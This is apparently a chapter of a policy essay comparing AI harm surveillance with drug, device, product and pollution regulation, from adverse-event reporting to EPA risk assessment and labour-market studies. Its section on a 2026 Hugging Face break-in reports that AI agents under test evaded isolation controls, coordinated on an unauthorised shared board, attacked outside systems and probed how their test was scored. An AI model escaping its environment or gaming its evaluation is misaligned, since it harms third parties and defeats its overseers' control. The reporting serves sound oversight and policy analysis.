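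Health records might have resolved the argument sooner. In European records covering 30 million people, Patadia and colleagues found that by late 2000 the heart-attack rate was 4.5 times as high among Vioxx users as among non-users, though their method did not correct for other differences between the two groups. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) compared British patients' use of Vioxx just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patients' earlier use. This method detected an excess of these events within two years of the drug's launch, while a more conventional comparison with other patients took three years. Over the whole period, the two methods estimated increases of 83 per cent and 18 per cent respectively.

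These reconstructions benefit from hindsight, since the researchers already knew which drug and disease to examine. An agency scanning thousands of drug-disease combinations would also turn up false alarms, and would have to decide which signals justified withdrawing a useful medicine.

### Missing reports and missing denominators

Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that voluntary reporting misses more than 90 per cent of serious drug reactions. Reporting seems little better for medical devices. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pools surveys of health professionals. About 45 per cent of them had come across an adverse event involving a device, and about 17 per cent had reported one.

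Analysts can't compare products by simply scaling up the number of reports, because the share of injuries that goes unreported varies between products, and so does the amount of use. Suppose surgeons use device A 100,000 times and it injures 20 patients, half of whom appear in reports. They use device B 5,000 times and it injures 10 patients, of whom one appears in a report. The agency sees ten reports about A and one about B, although B is ten times as dangerous per use. To discover this, the agency needs the true number of injuries and the number of uses (the denominator) for each device.

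The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using device reports to calculate rates, track rates over time or compare products. Late reporting by manufacturers distorts the figures further. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, describes a study in which three manufacturers accounted for 54.8 per cent of late reports. According to BMJ Group's summary of the same research, among reports with usable dates, 22.4 per cent of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9 per cent of those on low-risk devices.

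The CPSC avoids some of these problems by collecting injury data itself. Its National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which supplied the counts of baby-walker injuries, records every emergency case linked to a consumer product at a sample of hospitals. The CPSC groups hospitals by size and location so that it can turn the sample into national estimates. The counts therefore do not depend on manufacturers' diligence or on newspaper coverage.

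The sample, however, has covered only about 70 of more than 5,000 emergency departments, with none in 14 states (CPSC, 2026). Each recorded injury therefore represents about 70 nationwide, and a product that sends 100 people a year to hospital would appear in the data once or twice a year. The agency plans to replace the system by early 2027 with one that takes electronic records from hospitals in all 50 states. Foley & Lardner's *CPSC Announces Updated National Electronic Injury Surveillance System* (2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers have asked the agency to pause, citing patient privacy, the use of AI and doubts about its legal authority.

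NEISS also lost coverage relevant to harm from software. Since 2000 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had paid to extend it to injuries with no link to a consumer product, including self-harm. Douglas reported for Reuters in 2025 that staff and budget cuts were ending this part of the programme. A hospital record of self-harm would seldom mention a chatbot, but without the record nobody can follow up the case to find out whether one was involved.

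### Medical devices that use AI

AI software already falls under adverse-event rules when it diagnoses or treats patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) searched FDA recall records for the 950 AI-enabled devices that the agency had cleared. Sixty devices (6.3 per cent) accounted for 182 recalls, mostly because of diagnostic or measurement errors. Most AI devices reach the market by a regulatory route that does not require new tests on patients. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the proportion for all devices that took that route.

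Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted slightly fewer recalled devices, 43 out of 903 (4.8 per cent), with a median of 458 days between authorisation and recall. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8 per cent of the devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6 per cent of those that had one. Lee and colleagues also found more recalls among untested devices. But the link became weak once Ren and colleagues accounted for other features, such as whether the product combined software with hardware, so the difference is not strong evidence that better testing prevents recalls.

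A recall is some evidence that surveillance works, because it shows that somebody found a fault. It is more worrying that many faults may never lead to a recall because nobody recognises them. Babic and colleagues linked 943 adverse-event reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI devices, and found that fewer than five products accounted for over 98 per cent of them. These products included a system that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose meter with a phone app. Their makers may have been unusually conscientious about reporting. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event. Two reports recorded a death, both involving users of the glucose meter, and neither description suggested that the meter was responsible.

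The reporting form also suits a broken pump better than a flawed prediction. An AI system may work well at the hospital where its developers tested it and badly at another with different patients, or it may get worse as the patients change. Suppose it misses 6 per cent of tumours in one group of patients and 4 per cent in everyone else. Each missed tumour looks like an ordinary diagnostic error, so no doctor sees a malfunction to report. Vioxx posed the same problem, but an AI product can also change while keeping its name. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9 per cent of authorised radiology AI devices had received software version updates, so an old report may describe a version that has since been replaced.

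Acclarent added AI to its TruDi navigation system, which helps surgeons locate their instruments inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. In about three years before the change, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, and afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. The system's current owner told Reuters that there was no credible evidence of a causal connection. The increase is large enough to deserve investigation, but it cannot show that the AI made surgery more dangerous without data on how many operations used the system before and after the change.

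### Chatbots and press reports

Companion chatbots, which talk to users as a friend or partner would, have no equivalent of the FDA's reporting system. The public has learnt of deaths linked to them mainly through lawsuits. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with invented characters on Character.AI. His mother sued the company and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to rule that a chatbot's output is constitutionally protected speech. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denies causing his death.

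Regulators have mostly responded by asking for information. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. A California law in force since January 2026 requires chatbot operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

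Such referrals will be hard to interpret without a comparison. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so among 50 million typical American users of a chatbot, about 7,000 would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised or lowered the rate by 1 per cent, the difference of 70 deaths would be indistinguishable from normal year-to-year variation. A court looking at one death has better evidence than a doctor had with Vioxx, because the transcript shows what the chatbot wrote and when. The court can use the transcript to identify reckless design, but not to determine how many other users the same design harmed or helped.

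Researchers have tried to fill the gap with public collections of AI incidents. The best known, the AI Incident Database, accepts submissions about events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did, and relies heavily on press reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs another, which finds incidents by searching news articles automatically. These collections can show that a type of failure has happened before, which may be all a careful developer needs to know, but they are poor at measuring how often it happens. Their totals rise when journalists take more interest in AI, just as reports about Vioxx rose after its withdrawal. They also miss harm that the victim cannot see. For example, a job applicant rejected by biased software usually cannot detect the bias, because the rejection email is the same one other applicants receive.

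### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious AI incident of 2026 injured nobody. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had entered its systems. The intruder turned out to be a large group of AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI had been testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were running with reduced safeguards and got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The incident was an actual break-in at Hugging Face, and also a near miss of a larger disaster, since agents with other aims might have done far more damage.

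OpenAI took a long time to find out. The behaviour had emerged in its research environment in May, more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that after an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learnt that it had already done so. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its responsibility on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended, and published a full technical report on 26 August.

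On the same day, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three of their researchers had spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

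The accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's report, described them as looking for answers that would let them pass the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. Better protection for answer keys would address the search for answers, but an agent that investigates whatever determines its score might get into many other systems.

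OpenAI's plans include stronger isolation, automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning and a central team for incidents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also states that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, the company had suitable safeguards but had not applied them where it was running its more dangerous experiments. Other developers may have the same gap, and near-miss reporting is meant to spread such lessons to them.

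The outside investigation had limits that would be unacceptable in an air-crash inquiry. OpenAI invited the investigators and set the terms. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the weeks in May when the behaviour first appeared. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to establish whether particular training runs produced such behaviour, which could take months. A reader commenting on a copy of the Redwood report called for investigators to have the same access that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has after an air crash, imposed by law if necessary.

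No federal agency had a comparable duty to investigate. The FTC could open an inquiry, and has since done so, but it was not required to. The FDA and the CPSC had no role because the agents were neither medical devices nor consumer products. A California statute requires developers to report some critical safety incidents to the state, but it does not require an agency to find the cause.

AI developers could provide much better data than drug companies do. A drug company cannot observe every patient who takes its drug, but a developer testing agents on its own servers can log every run. It could report how many runs it carried out, how many included an attempt by an agent to leave the test environment, and how many of those attempts succeeded. A law could base its definition of a reportable incident on the rule for medical devices, which covers any malfunction that would be likely to cause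 serious injury if it recurred.

### Do disasters give warning?

If small accidents reliably came before large ones, a regulator could wait for the small ones and still prevent a catastrophe. Aviation is the best evidence that this can work. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

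The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, passes on safety warnings from pilots and controllers. They send their reports to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. People therefore have a reason to describe mistakes that nobody else saw. An AI developer has much less reason to do so while only an enforcement agency and the press are likely to receive its report.

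Collecting near misses is not enough to prevent accidents, even in aviation. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then examined records of about 944,000 airline take-offs and landings there over roughly the previous three years. On 85 occasions, about two a month, a helicopter and an airliner had passed within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The aviation regulator had access to the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

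Which small accidents a regulator counts also matters. BP's refinery at Texas City recorded its lowest injury rate ever in the year before a 2005 explosion killed 15 workers there. Injury rates count accidents such as slips and cuts, which have little to do with explosions. Earlier releases of flammable vapour from the same stack were the useful warnings, because they involved the same failure. By this standard, the Hugging Face incident provides a good deal of evidence about whether agents can escape, coordinate and go unnoticed, but very little about whether someone will use a chatbot to make a pathogen.

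Some hazards give no useful warning. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because a form of lithium they had assumed was inert took part in the reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew later died. No smaller accident had exposed the mistake, since the reaction mattered only in a full-sized bomb with that fuel, so safety depended on getting the physics right beforehand.

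A contagious pathogen may be similar. Unlike a chemical leak, which can be small, an infection that spreads easily enough to cause a pandemic keeps growing unless somebody contains it, so the first escape could be the disaster. Attackers' failures can give warning, though officials may misread it. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo killed eight people with nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, and the police focused on an innocent resident. Nine months later the sect attacked the Tokyo underground. The alleged ricin plot in India could be a similar warning about chatbots. A police investigation uncovered it, and an AI incident reporting system might not have recorded it.

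## Population studies: harm spread thinly over many people

An incident report starts when someone notices an injury and suspects a cause. This rarely happens with air pollution, yet EPA has regulated it for half a century. Researchers compare rates of illness between large groups with different exposures, and the agency uses the results to predict how many people will fall ill at a given level of pollution.

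### From a chemical to a number of cancers

A committee of the National Research Council set out the standard four-step procedure in 1983. The first step, hazard identification, usually relies on animal tests and studies of heavily exposed workers. The second measures the dose-response relation, the link between the amount of exposure and the frequency or severity of harm. The third, exposure assessment, estimates how much of the substance people take in. The fourth, risk characterisation, combines these results into an estimate of the harm and describes its uncertainty.

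Suppose 1,000 workers spend their lives breathing a solvent at 100 parts per billion, and 50 more of them develop cancer than otherwise would, an added risk of 5 per cent. The air outside contains 0.02 parts per billion, 5,000 times less. If risk is proportional to exposure, the public's added risk is also 5,000 times smaller, or 1 in 100,000. Across 300 million people, that makes 3,000 extra cancers, the same number as in the opening example.

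Most of the scientific argument is about whether risk rises in proportion to exposure. If it instead rises with the square of the exposure, the same workers' data would imply fewer than one extra cancer in the whole country. If the body can handle any exposure below 1 part per billion, there would be none. Researchers cannot settle the matter by studying the public directly, because cancer is so common that they would need tens of billions of people in each group to detect an increase of 1 in 100,000.

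Risk assessors use biology to judge how risk changes at low doses. A chemical that damages DNA might start a tumour by altering a single cell, which is a reason to assume that risk falls in a straight line with dose, all the way to zero. Other chemicals cause harm only once they overwhelm the body's defences, which suggests a safe threshold. EPA usually assumes a straight line for carcinogens that damage DNA and for those whose mechanism is unknown. Critics object that this can predict thousands of deaths when none occur. Defenders reply that people already have other exposures and illnesses, so a small extra dose may harm some of them.

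Courts have let EPA make this choice when the statute is broad enough. In 1985 the agency set a goal of zero for five known or probable carcinogens in drinking water, and industry groups argued that the Supreme Court's benzene ruling required EPA to show a significant risk first. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987) because the Safe Drinking Water Act covered any contaminant that "may have any adverse effect". The goals were not enforceable, but EPA had to set binding limits as close to them as feasible.

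The same case also involved vinylidene chloride, for which the evidence of cancer was much weaker. A dozen long-term animal studies had found no sign of cancer, and two flawed ones had found a possible effect. EPA based its goal on the chemical's damage to the liver and kidneys, then divided the figure by ten in case the chemical also caused cancer. The D.C. Circuit accepted this too. An agency can therefore tighten a limit partway when a hazard is uncertain, at least where it regulates something that can be adjusted gradually, such as a concentration.

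### How much risk EPA accepts

EPA still had to decide how small a risk is small enough. Its best-known answer came in the *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), which dealt with benzene escaping from industrial plants into the surrounding air.

The agency first considers the most exposed person, someone who breathes the highest estimated concentration near a plant 24 hours a day for 70 years. It presumes that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 is acceptable for that person. It then tries to reduce the risk to about 1 in a million for as many people as possible, and at this stage it may consider cost and technical feasibility. Congress kept this approach when it rewrote this part of the Clean Air Act in 1990.

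EPA based both numbers on a judgment about acceptable risk, not on toxicology. To make that judgment, it surveyed risks that Americans already lived with and found lifetime risks of early death ranging from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million. It concluded that no single factor could define acceptability and warned that nobody could estimate risks as precisely as the agency could state its goals.

The rule's controls on benzene storage tanks reduced the highest individual risk from as much as 4 in 10,000 to about 3 in 100,000. EPA expected plants making ethylbenzene and styrene, two ingredients of plastics, to cause one cancer nationwide every 300 years at their existing emissions. Further controls on these plants would have cost about $200,000 a year and removed less than 1 per cent more of the emissions, so the agency required none.

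A limit on individual risk can miss diffuse harm. The pollutant in the example poses a risk of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the presumptive limit, but causes 3,000 cancers over a 70-year lifetime, or about 43 a year. EPA considered a ceiling of one cancer case a year for each type of source and decided against any fixed number, but it stated that a low individual risk could be unacceptable if enough people were exposed. The agency therefore takes the total number of cases into account and uses its judgement to decide how much weight to give it.

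### Lead in petrol

American refiners began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to make engines run smoothly. Several workers who made the additive soon died of lead poisoning, but a committee advising the Surgeon General concluded in 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban. The committee could recognise acute poisoning but had no means of detecting a small effect on millions of children.

In the 1970s, the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues collected baby teeth from schoolchildren in two Massachusetts towns, because teeth store a record of past lead exposure that a single blood test may miss. They compared 58 children whose teeth contained a lot of lead with 100 whose teeth contained little. After adjusting for family differences such as parents' intelligence and education, they reported in 1979 that the high-lead group scored about 4.5 points lower on IQ tests.

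No parent or teacher could have noticed a loss of a few IQ points in one child, since a child who scores 98 instead of 102 seems normal. Across a population, a loss of this size matters a good deal. If average IQ falls from 100 to 95.5 and the spread stays the same, the share of people scoring below 70 nearly doubles, from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent.

Needleman's study of 158 children could have been wrong, and critics attacked his methods for years. Later studies followed children from birth in several countries, and in 2005 Lanphear and colleagues pooled seven of them, covering 1,333 children. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, and a further rise from 10 to 20 with a loss of only 1.9. The damage per unit of lead was greatest at low exposures, so even the straight-line assumption would have understated the damage at those levels.

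EPA acted before all this evidence was in. It ordered the first reductions in the lead used in petrol in 1973, made a much deeper cut in 1985 and finished the phase-out for road vehicles in 1996. National surveys showed that average blood lead fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in petrol lead. This was better evidence than a comparison of towns, because the country's exposure changed quickly while most other things about it did not. EPA's economists estimated that the benefits of the 1985 cut would be around ten times its costs if they included the effect on adults' blood pressure.

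The delay still did considerable harm. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points each, or about 824 million points in total.

### Fine particles

Fine particles, known as PM2.5, are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come largely from burning fuel. The most influential early evidence came from Harvard's Six Cities study, which ran from the 1970s to the 1990s (KIOS, *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits*, 2026). Its researchers recruited about 8,000 adults, recorded their smoking, weight, education and work, and followed them for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for these differences, they reported in 1993 that the death rate in the dirtiest city, Steubenville in Ohio, was 26 per cent higher than in the cleanest.

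The two cities' average particle levels differed by nearly 19 micrograms per cubic metre, so the result implies a change in the death rate of a little over 1 per cent for each microgram. In a city with 10,000 deaths a year, a reduction of one microgram would prevent more than 100 of them. The death certificates would list heart attacks and lung disease, and nothing on them would distinguish the deaths that pollution had caused.

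The Harvard study covered only six cities, and people in Steubenville might have differed from people in the other five in ways nobody recorded. In 1995, a much larger study of around half a million adults found an association in the same direction. Industry groups disputed both studies, but an independent team that obtained the original data broadly confirmed them in 2000. EPA had already issued its first PM2.5 standard in 1997, more than 20 years after the Harvard researchers began.

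Bryan Hubbell and Alan Krupnick, economists at the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, report in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (2026) that expert panels have consistently supported a causal link between air pollution and early death, with risk rising in a straight line with concentration and no safe threshold. Some recent researchers have found that risk rises more steeply at low concentrations, as it does with lead. Others have found that life expectancy rose as the air became cleaner.

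In 2024 EPA tightened the annual standard for fine particulate matter from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9. It expected this to prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and 290,000 lost workdays in 2032. The D.C. Circuit upheld the standard on 26 June 2026, according to ELR's *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). The Trump administration had asked the court to strike it down. Harvard EELP's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* describes this request as an attempt to avoid repealing the standard through a new rulemaking.

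### What a prevented death is worth

To compare such benefits with the cost of cleaner engines and chimneys, economists use the value of a statistical life. The name is misleading, because they are pricing small changes in risk, not any particular person's life. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $120 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $12 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $12 million. Economists estimate it from surveys and from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. The EPA has long used $7.4 million in 2006 prices, which is roughly $12 million today.

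If the pollutant's 3,000 cancers were all fatal, preventing them would be worth about $36 billion, ignoring any discount for deaths far in the future. Filters costing $5 billion would therefore be worth buying even if the straight-line estimate were seven times too high. An agency can use this kind of calculation to act before scientists have settled the shape of the curve.

In its January 2026 economic analysis of a rule on gas turbines, EPA (2026) announced that it was "no longer monetizing" the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It would report only the change in emissions until it had enough confidence in its models. EPA argued that precise dollar figures had given the public a false impression of certainty. Analysts had often multiplied each ton of pollution by a national average value, although a ton released upwind of a large city does more harm than one released in a desert.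 EPA also doubted the estimates for air that already meets the national standard.

The same analysis still gave costs in dollars, estimating that the turbine rule would save industry between $34 million and $87 million over eight years at a 3 per cent discount rate. The missing health figures were probably small, because EPA expected the rule to reduce nitrogen oxides slightly by 2032. They would have been much larger for the 2024 particle standard. That rule's estimated net benefits of $46 billion, at up to $77 for every dollar spent, imply a cost of about $600 million. Under the new practice, EPA would report that cost in dollars but put no dollar value on the 4,500 lives.

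An EPA spokeswoman told reporters that the agency still considers and values the effects on health, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings from key air pollution* (2026). Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) reports that the agency promises to resume putting a dollar value on them once updated models meet "rigorous" standards.

Hubbell and Krupnick answer that EPA had published ranges and alternative estimates for decades, using methods that the National Academies and other outside panels had reviewed. Hubbell led the team that built the agency's software for these estimates, so he is partly defending his own work, but his strongest point does not depend on its quality. EPA still estimates costs, which are also uncertain because companies often find cheaper ways to comply than anyone predicted. Uncertainty is a poor reason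 to leave a benefit blank, because a reader who adds up the columns will treat the blank as zero.

The legal effect is narrower than some critics suggest. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points out that the Clean Air Act generally does not require EPA to weigh industry's costs against a dollar value for health, and that this requirement comes from presidential orders. The particle standard survived in court without such a comparison. The agency mainly loses a way to choose between options and to defend a strict rule in public.

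Outside economists can still supply the numbers. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that recent and proposed rollbacks of vehicle and power-plant standards will cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050. It puts the health benefits lost from the power-plant repeal alone at more than double EPA's estimate of the savings. But an agency may ignore an outside estimate more easily than its own.

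### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

A population study of AI, like one of lead, needs a way to measure exposure, a group with little or no exposure, and an outcome that researchers can count. The labour market comes closest to providing all three.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for employers. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five equal groups by exposure, using ratings of how far a language model could help with or take over each occupation's tasks. The comparison group is workers of the same age in the three least exposed groups.

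Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. This left employment in the exposed groups 19 per cent below where it would have been had it grown at the same rate as in the others. By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, and less because of layoffs. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of economy-wide job losses.

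The pattern also varied with how people use AI. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where users of Anthropic's Claude mostly had it do tasks for them, but not where it mostly assisted them. This looks a little like a dose-response relation, and it is harder to explain by a general slump in office work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. Some of the divergence between occupations predates ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They also measure exposure by what AI could do in an occupation, not by how much workers there actually use it.

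Remote work is a serious rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring, because many of the jobs that a chatbot can help with can also be done from home. A manager may be less willing to hire a beginner who won't have a colleague sitting nearby. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work were each associated with a fall in junior hiring when examined separately. When they estimated the two together, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI shrank sharply, often becoming indistinguishable from zero.

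The timing partly supports them. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. The economist Joshua Mask has also found lower pay among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm among new workers in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026).

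But remote work became common in 2020 and the gap was still widening in mid-2026, which fits an improving technology better than a change in office habits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their result persists when they control for remote work. The two teams use different data, outcomes and methods, so neither result refutes the other. Forked Lightning suggests that both causes may be at work, because once firms had reorganised junior jobs into tasks that people could do remotely, it became easier to give those tasks to a machine. If so, there may be no AI effect separate from the effect of remote work.

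Comparing firms that adopt AI with similar firms that do not would help, although firms may adopt AI because they already plan to hire less. Even if a regulator had a perfect estimate, an applicant whom nobody hires has suffered no injury that American law recognises, and no federal agency has a general power to restrict a product because employers who use it need fewer staff. Other people may also gain from cheaper services. Retraining or tax policy would be a more natural response than an order against a developer.

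### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Psychological harm is harder to study, partly because it is less definite than whether someone has a job. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people. Like a count of adverse events, the figure does not show how many of these people would have been lonely or dependent on something else without the chatbot.

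In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

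Participants who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial. This result looks most like evidence of harm, but participants chose how long to talk rather than being randomly assigned a duration, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The randomised comparisons are more reliable and gave smaller, mixed results. For example, conversations on personal topics slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence.

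The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can help a developer choose between two designs but cannot show whether chatbots make people lonelier overall. It lasted only four weeks, while the deaths that led to lawsuits over chatbots followed months of conversation.

Economists obtained better evidence about Facebook because the company opened its site to American colleges one group at a time from 2004. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared the mental health of students at colleges that had Facebook with that of students at colleges still waiting for it. They found that its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. ChatGPT allowed no such comparison because it reached most countries on the same day. However, developers often release new features, such as a more expressive voice or a longer memory,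 to some users before others. A regulator could require them to choose the first users at random and share the results. That would cost little and give researchers the unexposed group they otherwise lack.

### Harm to society as a whole

Adding up effects on individuals may still miss harm to society as a whole. In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha distinguishes individual and group harm from societal harm, which damages an interest everyone shares, such as fair elections or the rule of law. If a chatbot nudges millions of voters slightly towards one party, the election is less fair, even though each voter may be content with the advice and none could show an injury worth suing over.

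Smuha models her proposals on environmental law, since clean air is also a shared interest. She proposes compulsory impact assessments open to public comment, independent monitoring of AI's effects, a right to information, and a right to sue without proof of personal injury. The right to sue would run into the standing rules of American federal courts. Monitoring, which avoids that problem, is probably the most useful of her proposals, because research on lead and particle pollution depended on publicly funded surveys and air monitors.

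The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh extends the idea to catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). Kasirzadeh contrasts a sudden "decisive" disaster caused by a very powerful system with an "accumulative" one, in which manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption each weaken society's ability to recover. Eventually, a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse.

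*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without an attack or even an obvious malfunction. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. A government that depends on citizens' taxes and soldiers' obedience has to give some weight to what they want. If AI systems came to do most of the work, these institutions would have less reason to respond to people, and people would have less power to correct them. Each step could be sensible for whoever took it, since a firm that refused to automate would lose business to firms that automated.

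Part of this mechanism can be seen in governments that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens than governments that live on taxes. Norway is a well-known exception, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that the outcome depends on what people do beforehand. The claim that the loss would be permanent and would spread across every institution at once is weaker. Voters could tax the owners of AI systems while they still had the power to do so, and people might use their own AI systems to defend their interests.

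EPA's four steps fit such dangers badly. The agency can regulate benzene one source at a time because each source adds its own share of cancers, whatever the others do. In Kasirzadeh's account the harms interact, so the damage done by one more deepfake depends on how far trust has already fallen. A small dose below a toxicologist's threshold is safe, but a society approaching Kasirzadeh's threshold might see few signs of the coming collapse and wrongly conclude that the next small harm was safe too.

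Some of the factors can be measured, including the share of national income that goes to workers, the share of government decisions that officials make themselves rather than delegate to software, and public trust in news. A steady fall in all of them would be a reason for concern. But there is only one world economy, so researchers have no unexposed one to compare it with, and nobody has seen how the process ends. The evidence can show the direction of change but not how far away the danger is.

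### Harms that resist counting

Kaminski has a more basic objection to the whole approach. She argues that risk regulation works best on problems that are easy to quantify and tends to hide other harms and the people who suffer them, who are often already marginalised. She adds that it can make political choices look technical, and that it is usually built on the assumption that society will adopt a technology and need only repair its faults. Fry similarly argues that any definition of risk contains a judgement about whose interests matter.

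The history of lead is a good reply to the first of these points. In 1926 a slight loss of intelligence across a generation was about as hard to count as a loss of autonomy seems now. Measuring the loss of intelligence took Needleman's studies of children's teeth, national blood surveys and several decades. Deaths from fine particles were similarly hard to count. KIOS reports that, by EPA's earlier estimates, cleaner air was preventing more than 230,000 of these deaths a year. If agencies had addressed only harms that were already countable, they would have missed two of the largest they ever dealt with.

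EPA's turbine analysis, by contrast, is a clear example of the political choice that Kaminski describes. An agency decides who should bear the burden of uncertainty when it chooses whether to value an uncertain benefit at its best estimate or leave it blank, but EPA presented that choice as a matter of modelling. The analysis also shows that agencies can stop counting a harm they once counted.

Her objection is also stronger for some AI harms than for others. Given access to companies' records, researchers could probably measure dependence on chatbots or lost entry-level jobs well enough to guide policy within a few years. It is less clear what they would measure to detect a loss of dignity in people judged by software, or a loss of freedom in people who know that a system is always monitoring them. Researchers studying lead, by contrast, could use intelligence tests that psychologists had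 already been giving for decades. Legislatures have usually protected dignity or privacy by granting rights, which a person can enforce without first proving how much the violation hurt.

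## Controlled trials: testing a product before it is sold

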